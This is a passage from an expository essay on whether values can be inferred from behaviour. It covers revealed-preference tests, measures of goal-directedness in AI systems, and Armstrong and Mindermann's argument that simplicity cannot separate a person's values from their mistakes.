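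The difficulty is deciding what counts as describing an outcome "properly". The apple was the last one, but it may also have been the greenest, or the nearest to the guest. An observer who mentions only that it was the last is already guessing at what the guest cares about. Someone from a place where good manners required a guest to finish the fruit might not think to mention it. Checking for consistency is mechanical once the description is settled, but behaviour alone does not determine which description to use.

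Sen's argument also applies to people who look consistent. A guest who takes an apple from each basket satisfies the condition, but if they care about manners and were not paying attention, they have still failed by their own standards.

### Momentary states or whole histories

Broome, Dreier and Sen discuss menus with a few options. In the essay that introduced the traveller, Richard Ngo faced the same problem for agents that act over a long time. He considered defining outcomes as states, meaning how the world is at one moment, or as whole histories, but neither definition works well.

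States are too restrictive because they leave out aims that seem ordinary. Suppose an author wants to write a book so good that at least one person will read it every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't show whether the author has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be missing or forged. Rohin Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had already played the rest. Ngo adds that many moral views are about histories. People who care about doing their duty or acting with integrity care how a result came about as well as what it is, and almost everyone thinks this way some of the time.

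If outcomes are histories, all these aims are allowed, but so is everything else, as Shah's construction shows.

One could try to keep describing outcomes as states by adding a record of the past to each state. For the author, the state might include whether someone has read the book in every year so far. This works, but we could equally add a record of whether a twitching robot has made every twitch that its policy prescribes. A preference for states in which that record is unbroken fits the robot perfectly, so we have to decide which records to allow. Ngo mentions a related objection from physics. If the laws of nature are reversible, the exact present state of the universe contains enough information to work out its past, including who read the book. But states described in that much detail are as fine-grained as histories, so the problem with histories returns.

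States can also be too fine-grained. Like Dreier, Ngo observes that nobody ever returns to exactly the same one. By the end of the loop the traveller is a little older and has new memories, so the three rides cannot show that the traveller's preferences are circular, even among momentary states. In everyday life we ignore such differences, just as we ignore the exact pattern of static on a television or the timing of rustling leaves. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take that as evidence of incoherence, although the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But sometimes a memory matters a lot. Someone who has tried a road and found it blocked is much better placed than someone at the same junction who has not.

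For people, the right description of outcomes is somewhere between states and histories, and has to include promises, performances and reputations but exclude television static. Ngo thought that any such description would rest on a judgement about what people consider important, and that the mathematical arguments for coherence would no longer apply to it directly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still applies to whatever outcomes we choose, but we can't use it to justify our choice.

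### Grouping histories by what anyone cares about

Wei Dai, commenting on Ngo's essay, proposed making that choice by treating two histories as the same outcome if and only if no optimisation process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. An optimisation process here is anything that steers the world towards some results and away from others, such as natural selection or a company designing a product. Dai reasoned that whatever process produces an agent will tend to detect and correct behaviour that counts as a loss for that process. Dai noted that decision theorists commonly use coarse outcomes of this kind, which people might actually care about.

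For example, a robot might twitch left or right ten times, following a sequence chosen at random from the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ones. If nobody cares which sequence occurs, all 1,024 count as the same outcome and must have the same utility. This rules out the utility function that assigns 1 to the robot's own sequence and 0 to the others.

The robot is still coherent under this rule, because a function that gives every outcome the same number fits any behaviour. The robot now counts as indifferent between the sequences, which is more sensible than saying it wants one of them in particular. Ruling out indifference as well would require a further assumption. Ngo considered forbidding preferences that are indifferent too often, but pointed out that "too often" is a matter of opinion.

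Dai's rule gives sensible results for people in easy cases but little help in hard ones. Plenty of people care about looking like a coward, taking the last apple or going on a pleasant tour. The rule therefore lets Maurice, the dinner guest and the traveller draw the distinctions they need, but it also lets the traveller who was merely confused draw them. The rule also has to specify whether the person under study is one of the optimisation processes. If so, we need to know what the traveller cares about before we can list the outcomes, which is what we were trying to find out. If not, we will misjudge anyone who cares about something that nobody else does. With billions of people in the world, there may be few differences that no one cares about.

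Another commenter, in a discussion with Shah, suggested looking at resources. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has limited energy, and an observer can ask whether it gets as much as it could from the energy it uses. Shah agreed that coherence theorems have substantial implications in such cases, but only if we assume that the agent has no preferences about how it uses the resource and wants other things that the resource can help it obtain. Both assumptions are easy to accept for the bacterium, but the first is in dispute for the traveller, because someone who enjoys taxi rides does care how they spend the $150.

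### Whether selection removes strange preferences

A later commenter on Shah's essay defended the original argument for coherence by pointing to how agents come about. In theory, someone who keeps paying to trade in a circle, as the traveller does, might very strongly prefer histories that contain those trades. The commenter replied that such preferences do not survive in practice. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by strengthening whatever behaviour scores well, a system that runs in circles will score badly if the score depends on later results. Natural selection similarly disfavours animals that waste energy. According to the commenter, this is why animals mostly behave as though they had ranked desires.

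A rejoinder in the same thread divided the argument into two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning what happens later rather than the actions along the way. The second describes how a highly competent agent will behave if it does. Training may well be a good reason to believe the first part, and the rejoinder's author strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this is an empirical premise about how particular agents arise, and no theorem establishes it. An agent could want to avoid all planning and act at random, and satisfy that desire perfectly. Shah had replied similarly to the claim that nobody would build a system with a bizarre utility function. He agreed, but said that the argument now depended on facts about the builders.

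The rejoinder seems right, but an observer of people may need only an empirical premise. Evolution makes it very unlikely that the traveller has an overwhelming desire for one exact sequence of muscle movements, so an observer can reasonably ignore that possibility. A mild taste for round trips is much harder to rule out on evolutionary grounds, because it does little harm and the curiosity behind it may even be useful. Selection also does not favour caring only about results. People who keep their promises when it is inconvenient may do well because others trust them, and keeping a promise is an aim about histories.

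Selection also depends on a standard of loss that may not be the person's own. In Grace's example, an AI system's owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the system then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The owner has a reason to change the system, even though its preferences were coherent. The change would show which differences matter to the owner. Similarly, a human trait can persist because it helped our ancestors to have children, whether or not the people who have it value what it leads to.

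As for how strong the pressure is, Grace observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and cites the choices in Allais's case. But these choices are incoherent only if the outcomes are sums of money. Suppose that a person's utility for money equals the number of dollars, except that ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is as bad for them as losing $1,000. The lottery in the first pair is then worth

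0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 2,399,

so they take the certain $2,400. In the second pair there is no certainty to turn down. The chance of $2,500 is worth 0.33 × 2,500 = 825 and the chance of $2,400 is worth 0.34 × 2,400 = 816, so they take the chance of $2,500, as many people do. Whether these people are evidence that evolution left us incoherent depends on whether they really mind that much about having turned down a sure thing.

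## Testing whether the attributed values explain anything

Once an observer has decided which outcomes count as the same, a person's choices can contradict each other, and economists have exact methods for finding these contradictions. Finding none may still mean little, because people who choose at random sometimes avoid contradictions too. The observer can also test whether the attributed values explain anything by checking how well they predict what the person does.

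### Contradictions in shopping

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that starts from what people buy and makes no assumptions about how much satisfaction they get from it. If you buy one basket of goods when another would have cost no more, your purchase reveals that you like the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, you must like the first better, since you could have bought the other and had money left for something extra. This reasoning assumes that you would always rather have more. Without some such assumption, any purchases would be consistent with complete indifference.

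*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what economists have built on this idea. The central test is the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which forbids cycles of preferences in which at least one preference is strict. For example, your purchases must not reveal that you like basket A at least as much as B, B at least as much as C, and C more than A.

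Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears in two weeks. In week 1 an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, and the shopper buys one apple and two pears. In week 2 the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one pear.

| | Cost of 1 apple and 2 pears | Cost of 2 apples and 1 pear |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 (bought) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Week 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 (bought) |

Each time, the shopper paid 5 when the other basket cost 4. The week 1 purchase reveals a strict preference for one apple and two pears, and the week 2 purchase reveals the opposite. No utility function that always ranks more fruit higher can fit both purchases.

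In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that circles are the only thing that can go wrong. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, then some utility function fits all of them, and on this function more is always better. To find one, we look for two numbers for each purchase t: the utility uₜ of the basket, and a positive number λₜ for how much an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. For every pair of purchases s and t, the numbers must satisfy

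uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t).

For our shopper, the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because both numbers are positive.

Now take a second shopper, who buys three apples and one pear in week 1, and one apple and three pears in week 2. Each basket cost 5, and the other would have cost 7. The numbers u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 meet the conditions, since 0 ≤ 0 + 2. Afriat's method turns them into a utility function for any number of apples a and pears p:

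U(a, p) = the smaller of a + 2p − 5 and 2a + p − 5.

Both baskets this shopper bought have a utility of 0. Every basket the shopper could have afforded satisfies a + 2p ≤ 5 in week 1 and 2a + p ≤ 5 in week 2, so its utility is at most 0 in either week. The shopper therefore maximised utility both times. Many other functions would fit these two purchases equally well.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

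A shopper who slips once in a hundred purchases can fail GARP, just as an erratic one does. Afriat therefore proposed a score, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index, for how serious the contradictions are. For a given fraction e between 0 and 1, a basket counts as rejected only if it would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The score is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear.

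The first shopper spent 5 and turned down a basket that cost 4. This counts as a rejection only if 5e ≥ 4, which means e must be at least 0.8. Below 0.8, neither purchase reveals anything about the other basket. At exactly 0.8, the comparisons are ties, so the shopper may like the two baskets equally. Above 0.8, both preferences are strict and contradict each other. The score is therefore 0.8.

A score of 0.8 means that the shopper wasted up to a fifth of their money. They spent 10 over the two weeks, but buying each basket in the week when it was cheaper would have cost 8. If prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for 4 and sell it to the shopper a week later for 5. The shopper would keep paying for nothing, like the confused traveller.

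*Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the index can equal 1, a perfect score, even when the choices violate GARP, if two baskets cost exactly the same. Suppose that apples and pears had both cost 1 in week 2. The shopper's two apples and one pear would then have cost 3, the same as one apple and two pears. The shopper's purchase would still contradict the one in week 1, but any e below 1 breaks the tie and removes the contradiction.

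### When passing the test means little

Some purchase records cannot contain a contradiction. If prices never change and a shopper spends all of an income that rises every year, each year's basket would have been too expensive in every earlier year. The purchases can reveal a preference for later baskets over earlier ones but never the reverse, so the shopper will satisfy GARP even if they choose at random.

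The two-week test above is only slightly more demanding. Suppose a shopper with 5 to spend each week picks at random from all the ways of spending it, including fractions of a fruit. In week 1 they can buy anything from no apples to five and spend the rest on pears. A third of these baskets, those with at most 5/3 apples, would also have been affordable in week 2. Likewise, a third of the possible week 2 baskets were affordable in week 1. The choices contradict each other only if each week's basket was affordable in the other week, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a random shopper has an 8/9 chance of passing.

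Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that a good result may be a triumph for economic theory or a warning that the conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". To tell which, they use a measure that they take from the economist Reinhard Selten:

predictive success = share of people who pass − share of possible behaviour that would pass.

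If 95% of real shoppers passed the two-week test, which 89% of possible behaviour would pass, predictive success would be 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If only 80% passed, it would be −0.09, worse than if everyone had shopped at random. If 60% of people passed a test that only 5% of possible behaviour would pass, the score would be 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, a much better result for the theory even though more people failed.

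Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers and found that it can radically change how well the economic theory appears to perform. The result depends partly on how one counts possible behaviour. Treating every way of spending the money as equally likely is convenient, but people who are not maximising anything may still spend out of habit, so doing better than random choice is a low standard for a theory of what someone values.

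### A test with 1,182 people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used a test that random choice almost never passes. They recruited 1,182 adults from an online panel representing Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands, and each participant made 25 choices. For each choice, the computer drew a sloping line on a graph, and the participant picked a position on it that set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. On one line, for example, a participant could have 20 blue points and 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then chose one of the two accounts, each with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received €0.25 a point for one randomly selected choice.

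The slope of the line works like the prices of apples and pears, since it determines how many red points a participant must give up for another blue one. The slopes varied at random, so the 25 lines crossed often, which gave participants many chances to contradict themselves. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 participants who picked points on the lines at random.

| | People | Random choosers |
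|---|---|---|
| Average efficiency score | 0.881 | 0.659 |
| No contradictions at all | 22.8% | none |
| Score above 0.925 | more than half | about 5% |

Predictive success is about 0.23 if passing means having no contradictions, and more than 0.45 if it means scoring above 0.925. There is no natural threshold. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, and 45.2% of the participants scored above that. Most participants were therefore neither perfectly consistent nor close to random.

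Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions. They found that younger, richer and better-educated participants were more consistent on average. Participants aged 16 to 34 scored 0.920, and those aged 65 and over scored 0.843. Households in which the person in charge of finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth on average than others with similar incomes, education and jobs. Controlling for past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness changed this very little.

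The link with wealth is some evidence that low scores reflect more than unusual tastes. If inconsistent participants had complicated values and pursued them well, we would not expect them to be poorer than similar households. But someone who cares little about money might both save less and take less trouble over an experiment that pays a few euros.

A low score can have several causes, and the score alone is not enough to identify which one applies. Choi and colleagues mention slips and miscalculations, simple rules that people adopt when a problem is too complex, and changes in an unrecorded factor that affects people's preferences. In the last case, a participant might have scored low despite choosing perfectly well every time.

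A high score can also mislead. A participant who puts every point into the blue account earns a perfect 1, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. This is hard to defend as a way of earning money, because the accounts are equally likely to pay out. When blue points are more expensive, putting everything into red would give the same chance of a larger prize.

To catch such cases, the researchers added a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the colours swapped, and calculated the score for all 50 choices together. Someone who always chose blue then appears to prefer blue half the time and red the other half, so their score drops sharply. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733, although only 29 participants had almost always put everything into the same account. The mirror test assumes that nobody cares about the colour of an account, which seems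 safe but is another decision about which outcomes count as the same.

Participants who always split their points equally also score 1. They may hate risk so much that only the smaller of the two amounts matters to them, or they may split equally because it is an easy way to finish the task. Choi and colleagues note that people can be consistent because they follow a simple rule, in which case the ranking their choices reveal may not be their real one.

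### Explaining choices with several rankings

A person who fails the test may still have values, with different ones guiding them on different occasions. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, worked out how much this can explain.

An observer who knows what a person would choose from every menu that can be made from four dishes could see any of 20,736 patterns of choice. There are only 24 ways to rank the dishes, so only one pattern in 864 fits a single ranking. A diner who orders salmon when the alternative is steak, but steak when snails and frogs' legs are also available, fits none of the 24. Two rankings are enough to fit these choices: one for restaurants that serve snails and frogs' legs, and another for restaurants that do not.

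Kalai and colleagues say that a set of rankings explains a person's choices if, for every menu, at least one of the rankings puts the chosen dish above everything else on it. They prove that N − 1 rankings can explain any choices among N items. The construction is easy to follow with the four dishes. Pick a dish that the diner does not order from the full menu, such as salmon, and write down three rankings:

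- steak first, salmon second
- snails first, salmon second
- frogs' legs first, salmon second

The order of the remaining dishes does not matter. When the diner orders steak, snails or frogs' legs, the ranking with that dish at the top explains the choice. The diner never orders salmon from the full menu, so whenever the diner does order it, at least one other dish is missing. The ranking that puts a missing dish first and salmon second explains that choice. These rankings therefore explain every choice, whatever the diner orders from the smaller menus.

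The fact that several rankings fit someone's choices is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the person has those values. It matters how few rankings are needed. A person whose choices fit a single ranking is coherent in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of items, N, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need all N − 1 rankings approaches 100%. If someone's choices among 50 items need 49 rankings, the rankings explain nothing, but if three are enough, the observer has found a pattern that random behaviour would almost never show.

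The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices measures how complicated the person's values would have to be, which is more useful to an observer than a yes-or-no answer to whether the person is coherent. The number is not very informative when there are few items. Any choices among three dishes can be explained with at most two rankings, so an observer learns nothing from finding that two are enough.

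The number of rankings needed to account for a person's choices also does not always match the number of things they care about. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who takes the most moral option available unless it would hurt them too much, in which case they do whatever is best for themselves. Accounting for this person's choices generally takes two rankings. Someone else takes the most moral option only if it is moral enough, and otherwise does whatever is best for themselves. This person also has two motives, but one ranking fits all their choices: options above the moral threshold come first, in order of how moral they are, and the rest follow in order of self-interest.

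Some rules that take only one sentence to state need many rankings. Someone who always takes the second-largest of N slices of cake needs log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is 3 for eight slices and 10 for a thousand. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale would need more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates, nearly as many as someone who chose at random. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude. For the cake, they think it better to include the wish not to look greedy in the description of the outcomes, and they agree with Amartya Sen that this requires information from outside the choices.

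### Prediction as the test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more general standard. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards something treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires when this strategy predicts behaviour well.

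Dennett used the example of a lectern in a lecture hall to show that the standard needs some care. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. But everyone already knew that it would not move, and whoever attributed the beliefs and desires chose them to fit that fact. The attribution adds no predictive power, so there is no reason to accept it.

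The same objection applies to the utility functions that fit any behaviour, since an observer has to know the behaviour before writing them down. An ordinary ranking, however, can be used to predict choices the observer hasn't seen. Rohin Shah, whose essay on coherence used one of those functions, also describes a ranking as a compact description of a person's choices. A single ranking of N items replaces a separate record for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For ten holiday destinations there are 45 pairs. If you have seen someone choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and so on down to the tenth, you have seen nine choices and can predict the other 36.

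Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest a measure that helps show how strong such a pattern is as evidence. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then choosing a policy that does nearly as well as possible by that function. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it.

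The ten destinations form 45 pairs. Someone who tosses a coin for each pair has a 1 in 2⁴⁵ chance of producing any particular pattern of choices. Someone who draws a ranking at random and follows it has a 1 in 10! chance (1 in 3,628,800) of producing any particular pattern that fits a ranking. The person following a ranking is therefore about 9.7 million times (2⁴⁵/10!) as likely to produce a given consistent set of choices as the person tossing coins.

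An observer could instead describe each destination partly by what the person turned down, as Maurice did when he defended his choices. Each of the resulting 90 outcomes would belong to only one pair, so a random ranking would settle each pair independently, with an even chance either way. Every pattern of choices would then be exactly as likely to come from a ranking as from coin tosses. The ratio would be 1, so consistent choices would no longer be evidence that the person has a ranking rather than choosing by coin toss.

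### Scoring predictions against chance

People do not follow their preferences perfectly, so a measure of prediction should allow for exceptions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, designed one for AI systems and other agents, with Dennett's idea as their starting point. They ask how well the hypothesis "it is pursuing U" predicts an agent's behaviour compared with chance. The calculation has four steps:

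1. Choose a utility function U and the outcomes it depends on.
2. For each level of success that an agent could have at pursuing U, find the most random behaviour that achieves this level. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it pursues U.
3. Of all these behaviours, take the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the agent's actions, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that pure chance would have given them.

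For a single decision in step 2, the probability that the agent chooses each option is proportional to exp(β × U), where β measures how reliably the agent goes for the better option. The agent chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is very large.

Suppose that the traveller wakes up each morning with a choice between the round trip and staying at home, and takes the trip nine times out of ten. Let U be 1 for the trip and 0 for home. The best prediction has β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which gives the trip a probability of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The score is

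0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The total over 20 mornings with 18 trips is about 7.4 nats, so this exact sequence of choices is roughly 1,600 (e^7.4) times as probable under the hypothesis as under coin tosses.

| How often the traveller takes the trip | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
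| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β compensates. The score is 0 if the agent cannot affect what U depends on, however much the agent might care about it. Dennett's lectern also scores 0 because it has only one option, so guessing at random would already predict its behaviour perfectly, and no theory about its desires can do better.

A person who always avoids something gets the same score as a person who always seeks it. If the traveller takes the trip nine times out of ten and loses $150 each time, the score for the hypothesis that U is money is also 0.37, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They mention that one could give the score a minus sign when the agent does worse than chance.

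### What the score depends on

The score means something only if U is restricted. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times, writes down the results, and then goes out or stays in each morning according to the list. If U can depend on the person's own actions and on the date, an observer can assign 1 to every action that matches the list and 0 to every other action. This U predicts all ten choices perfectly and scores 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 nats, the maximum. If U can depend only on whether the person is out or at home, and the list has five of each, the score is 0.

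MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, and note that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for some utility function over its own actions. They avoid it by choosing outcomes that exclude the agent's actions, such as a mouse's final position in a grid. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated utility functions, which would require deciding what counts as complicated.

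Leaving actions out of U works well for a mouse looking for cheese but less well for people. The traveller ends every day in San Francisco whether or not they take the trip. If U can depend only on where the traveller finishes and how much money they have left, it can't represent a love of round trips, and the traveller appears to be avoiding money. This restriction also excludes aims such as keeping a promise, as does describing outcomes as momentary states.

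The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In the traveller's case, this means having some idea of how each morning would have gone if they had stayed at home, as well as a record of their trips.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In several of their examples, the agent's behaviour cannot affect whether it reaches the goal. In one, a mouse wanders around a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing it. Another example replaces the mouse with a stone. A third replaces the cheese with a black hole, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

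MacDermott and colleagues' measure can handle these cases by giving all three a score of 0, provided that U depends only on whether the agent gets the cheese or reaches the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that when the cheese is missing, 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This is true, but it matters little if we treat the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. We can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese from its behaviour in a grid without any, but we can add cheese to test this.

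In a more troublesome version of the case, a person spends an hour searching the house for a ring that, unknown to them, has fallen down a drain. They plainly want the ring, but no search of the house can affect whether they get it, so the score is 0. An observer has to know that they think the ring is in the house to recognise what they want, so the measure does not remove the need for information about beliefs.

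A harder objection concerns how specific a goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse running towards cheese wants that piece or any cheese, whether it wants to eat it now or store it, and whether it would be content with only the protein. Experiments can answer some of these questions. If we swap the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse still runs towards it, it did not want cheddar in particular. But each experiment compares only some of the possibilities, and there are always others nobody has thought of. For people, some of the questions may have no answer, because someone who wants cheese may never have considered whether they would accept a vegan substitute.

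Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice in the same grid. If one sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. An outside observer faces the same difficulty with people. A customer who walks away from a rug stall may not want the rug, or may be hoping for a lower price. Working out what each party expects the other to do takes further assumptions, and they show that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This limits what we can measure in practice, but as they say, failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

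Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures only how well a modelling framework fits a system, not any underlying property of the system. Dennett would have disagreed with part of this, because he regarded belief as perfectly objective, even though we can discern it only by taking the intentional stance. A score can depend on a choice of outcomes without being arbitrary, much as a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground. Once two observers agree on the outcomes and on what the traveller did, they will calculate the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard are right, however, that the observers cannot use the number to decide which outcomes to agree on.

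### Good predictions from the wrong values

A more serious problem is that the wrong values can give the best prediction. MacDermott and colleagues found an example in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour for each version. As the goal grew and became easier to reach, the score for the agent's real reward function fell. A function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares predicted the behaviour better, because the agent always headed for those.

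Someone who would be happy in any of three cafés may always go to the closest. An observer who wanted to predict their visits as accurately as possible would conclude that they like only that one. Closing that café for a day would correct the mistake, but an observer whose predictions were already excellent might see no reason to try this.

The measure also cannot reliably separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions are connected to a result only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate step as for the result. Suppose a commuter's actions at the ticket machine are connected to getting to work only through the ticket. The commuter will then score at least as high for wanting tickets as for wanting to be at work. To learn that the ticket is only a means, an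 observer has to look at other situations, such as a day when the trains are free.

New situations can help with the traveller too. Suppose the taxi company offers all three rides as a package for $150. Someone who loves round trips should buy it, but someone who is drawn to each new city and never adds up the fares may refuse once they see the total. If the traveller refuses the package but keeps buying the rides one at a time, an observer can soon predict both choices accurately. Perhaps the traveller really does value each city more when a taxi is waiting to go there, or perhaps they want to stay home and keep giving in to temptation. These accounts disagree about what the traveller values, but they predict the same purchases, so no measure of prediction can favour one over the other.

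## Why simplicity does not separate values from mistakes

When two theories predict the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this rule cannot separate what a person values from what they get wrong, even for an observer who knows everything the person would ever do. If they are right, simplicity cannot settle whether a traveller loves round trips or keeps giving in to temptation. Stuart Armstrong had expected simplicity to help when he began to work on the problem.

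### An agent with two buttons

Armstrong introduced the problem in an essay, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, with an agent that presses one of two buttons, red or blue, each turn. The agent is programmed only to start with red, switch colour each time an outside observer presses a third button, X, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

Armstrong gives three reward functions that the agent could plausibly have:

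- One point for each press of red. Pressing X then overrides the agent, like coercive brain surgery.
- One point for each press of blue. Pressing X then frees the agent, as if from annoying social obligations.
- One point for each press of whichever colour the agent is currently set to. Pressing X then changes which button gives the agent pleasure, and the agent is always fully rational.

Suppose that the agent has ten turns, and that the observer either leaves X alone or presses it once, after the fourth turn.

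| What the agent values | Points if X is never pressed | Points if X is pressed after turn four |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing red | 10 | 4 |
| Pressing blue | 0 | 6 |
| Pressing the current colour | 10 | 10 |

All three accounts predict the same button presses, but they differ on how an observer could help the agent. On the first account, the observer should not press X. On the second, the observer should press it at once, and on the third, pressing it makes no difference.

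Similar doubts arise about people. Someone might save carefully when sober and gamble after a few drinks. Perhaps the drink overrides their wish to save, or frees them from inhibitions they would rather not have, or gives them different wishes for the evening.

Some commenters thought the agent too simple to have values. One compared it to a retractable pen, which stops marking paper when you press a button. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially those we have not examined much, are swayed in the same way by things that may or may not be relevant. Another commenter preferred the example of chess programs, which plan ahead, and imagined some that care about keeping their bishops as well as about winning. Armstrong asked how we could tell such a program from one that only wants to win but overrates bishops because someone programmed it badly.

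### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the causes of a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes the person's skill at getting what they want, their biases and their oversights.

Let π be the person's actual policy. A planner p and a reward function R together are a decomposition of π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of π, so watching the person for longer would teach the observer nothing.

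Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

They call this proof trivial, but it shows that complete knowledge of what someone would do does not rule out any values unless we also know something about how that person turns values into actions. The utility functions that fit any behaviour assumed that everyone is perfectly rational. With a planner, an observer can also attribute values that the person pursues badly or never pursues.

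Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is for utilities, which is harmless. The second is that an observer may have seen the person in too few environments. Watching the person in more environments can correct this, but it does not help here because the observer already knows what the person would do in every environment.

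### Five accounts of Nora

Suppose that Nora faces only three situations, and that this is her whole policy:

| Situation | What Nora does | What she could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague offers her a biscuit | Eats it | Declines |
| She orders groceries for the week | Orders fruit | Orders biscuits |
| A friend asks for help moving house | Helps | Makes an excuse |

Most people would guess that Nora wants to eat well and help her friends, but gives in when a biscuit is in front of her. This guess decomposes her behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives 1 to declining the biscuit, ordering fruit and helping, and 0 to everything else. The planner picks the action with the higher reward, except that it always picks eating when food is within reach.

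Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs, which they call degenerate:

1. The planner ignores values and simply returns the table above. The reward function gives 0 to everything. Nora wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.
2. The planner is greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to the alternative. Nora wants exactly what she gets, including the biscuit.
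3. The planner is anti-greedy and always picks the action with the lowest reward. The reward function gives −1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to the alternative. Nora hates everything she does and never manages to do anything else.

An observer can build these pairs for any policy without knowing anything else about the person. The pairs also don't show which of Nora's actions are mistakes, since none of them are on the first two accounts and all of them are on the third.

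The sensible account has a rival of its own. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p, which flips every sign in the reward function it receives and then passes the result to p. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

So if a planner and reward function fit someone's behaviour, their mirror image fits it too, with exactly opposite values. The table shows the rewards for all five accounts. In each cell, the first number is for what Nora does and the second is for the alternative.

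| Account | Biscuit | Groceries | Friend | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher number, but eats food within reach |
| Ignores values | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Returns the policy |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Picks the higher number |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower number |
| Mirror image | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Picks the lower number, but eats food within reach |

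The opposite interpretation is that Nora wants to eat badly and let her friends down. She fails at both when she orders fruit and helps with the move, and she gets what she wants only when a colleague offers her a biscuit.

### How badly a helper could do

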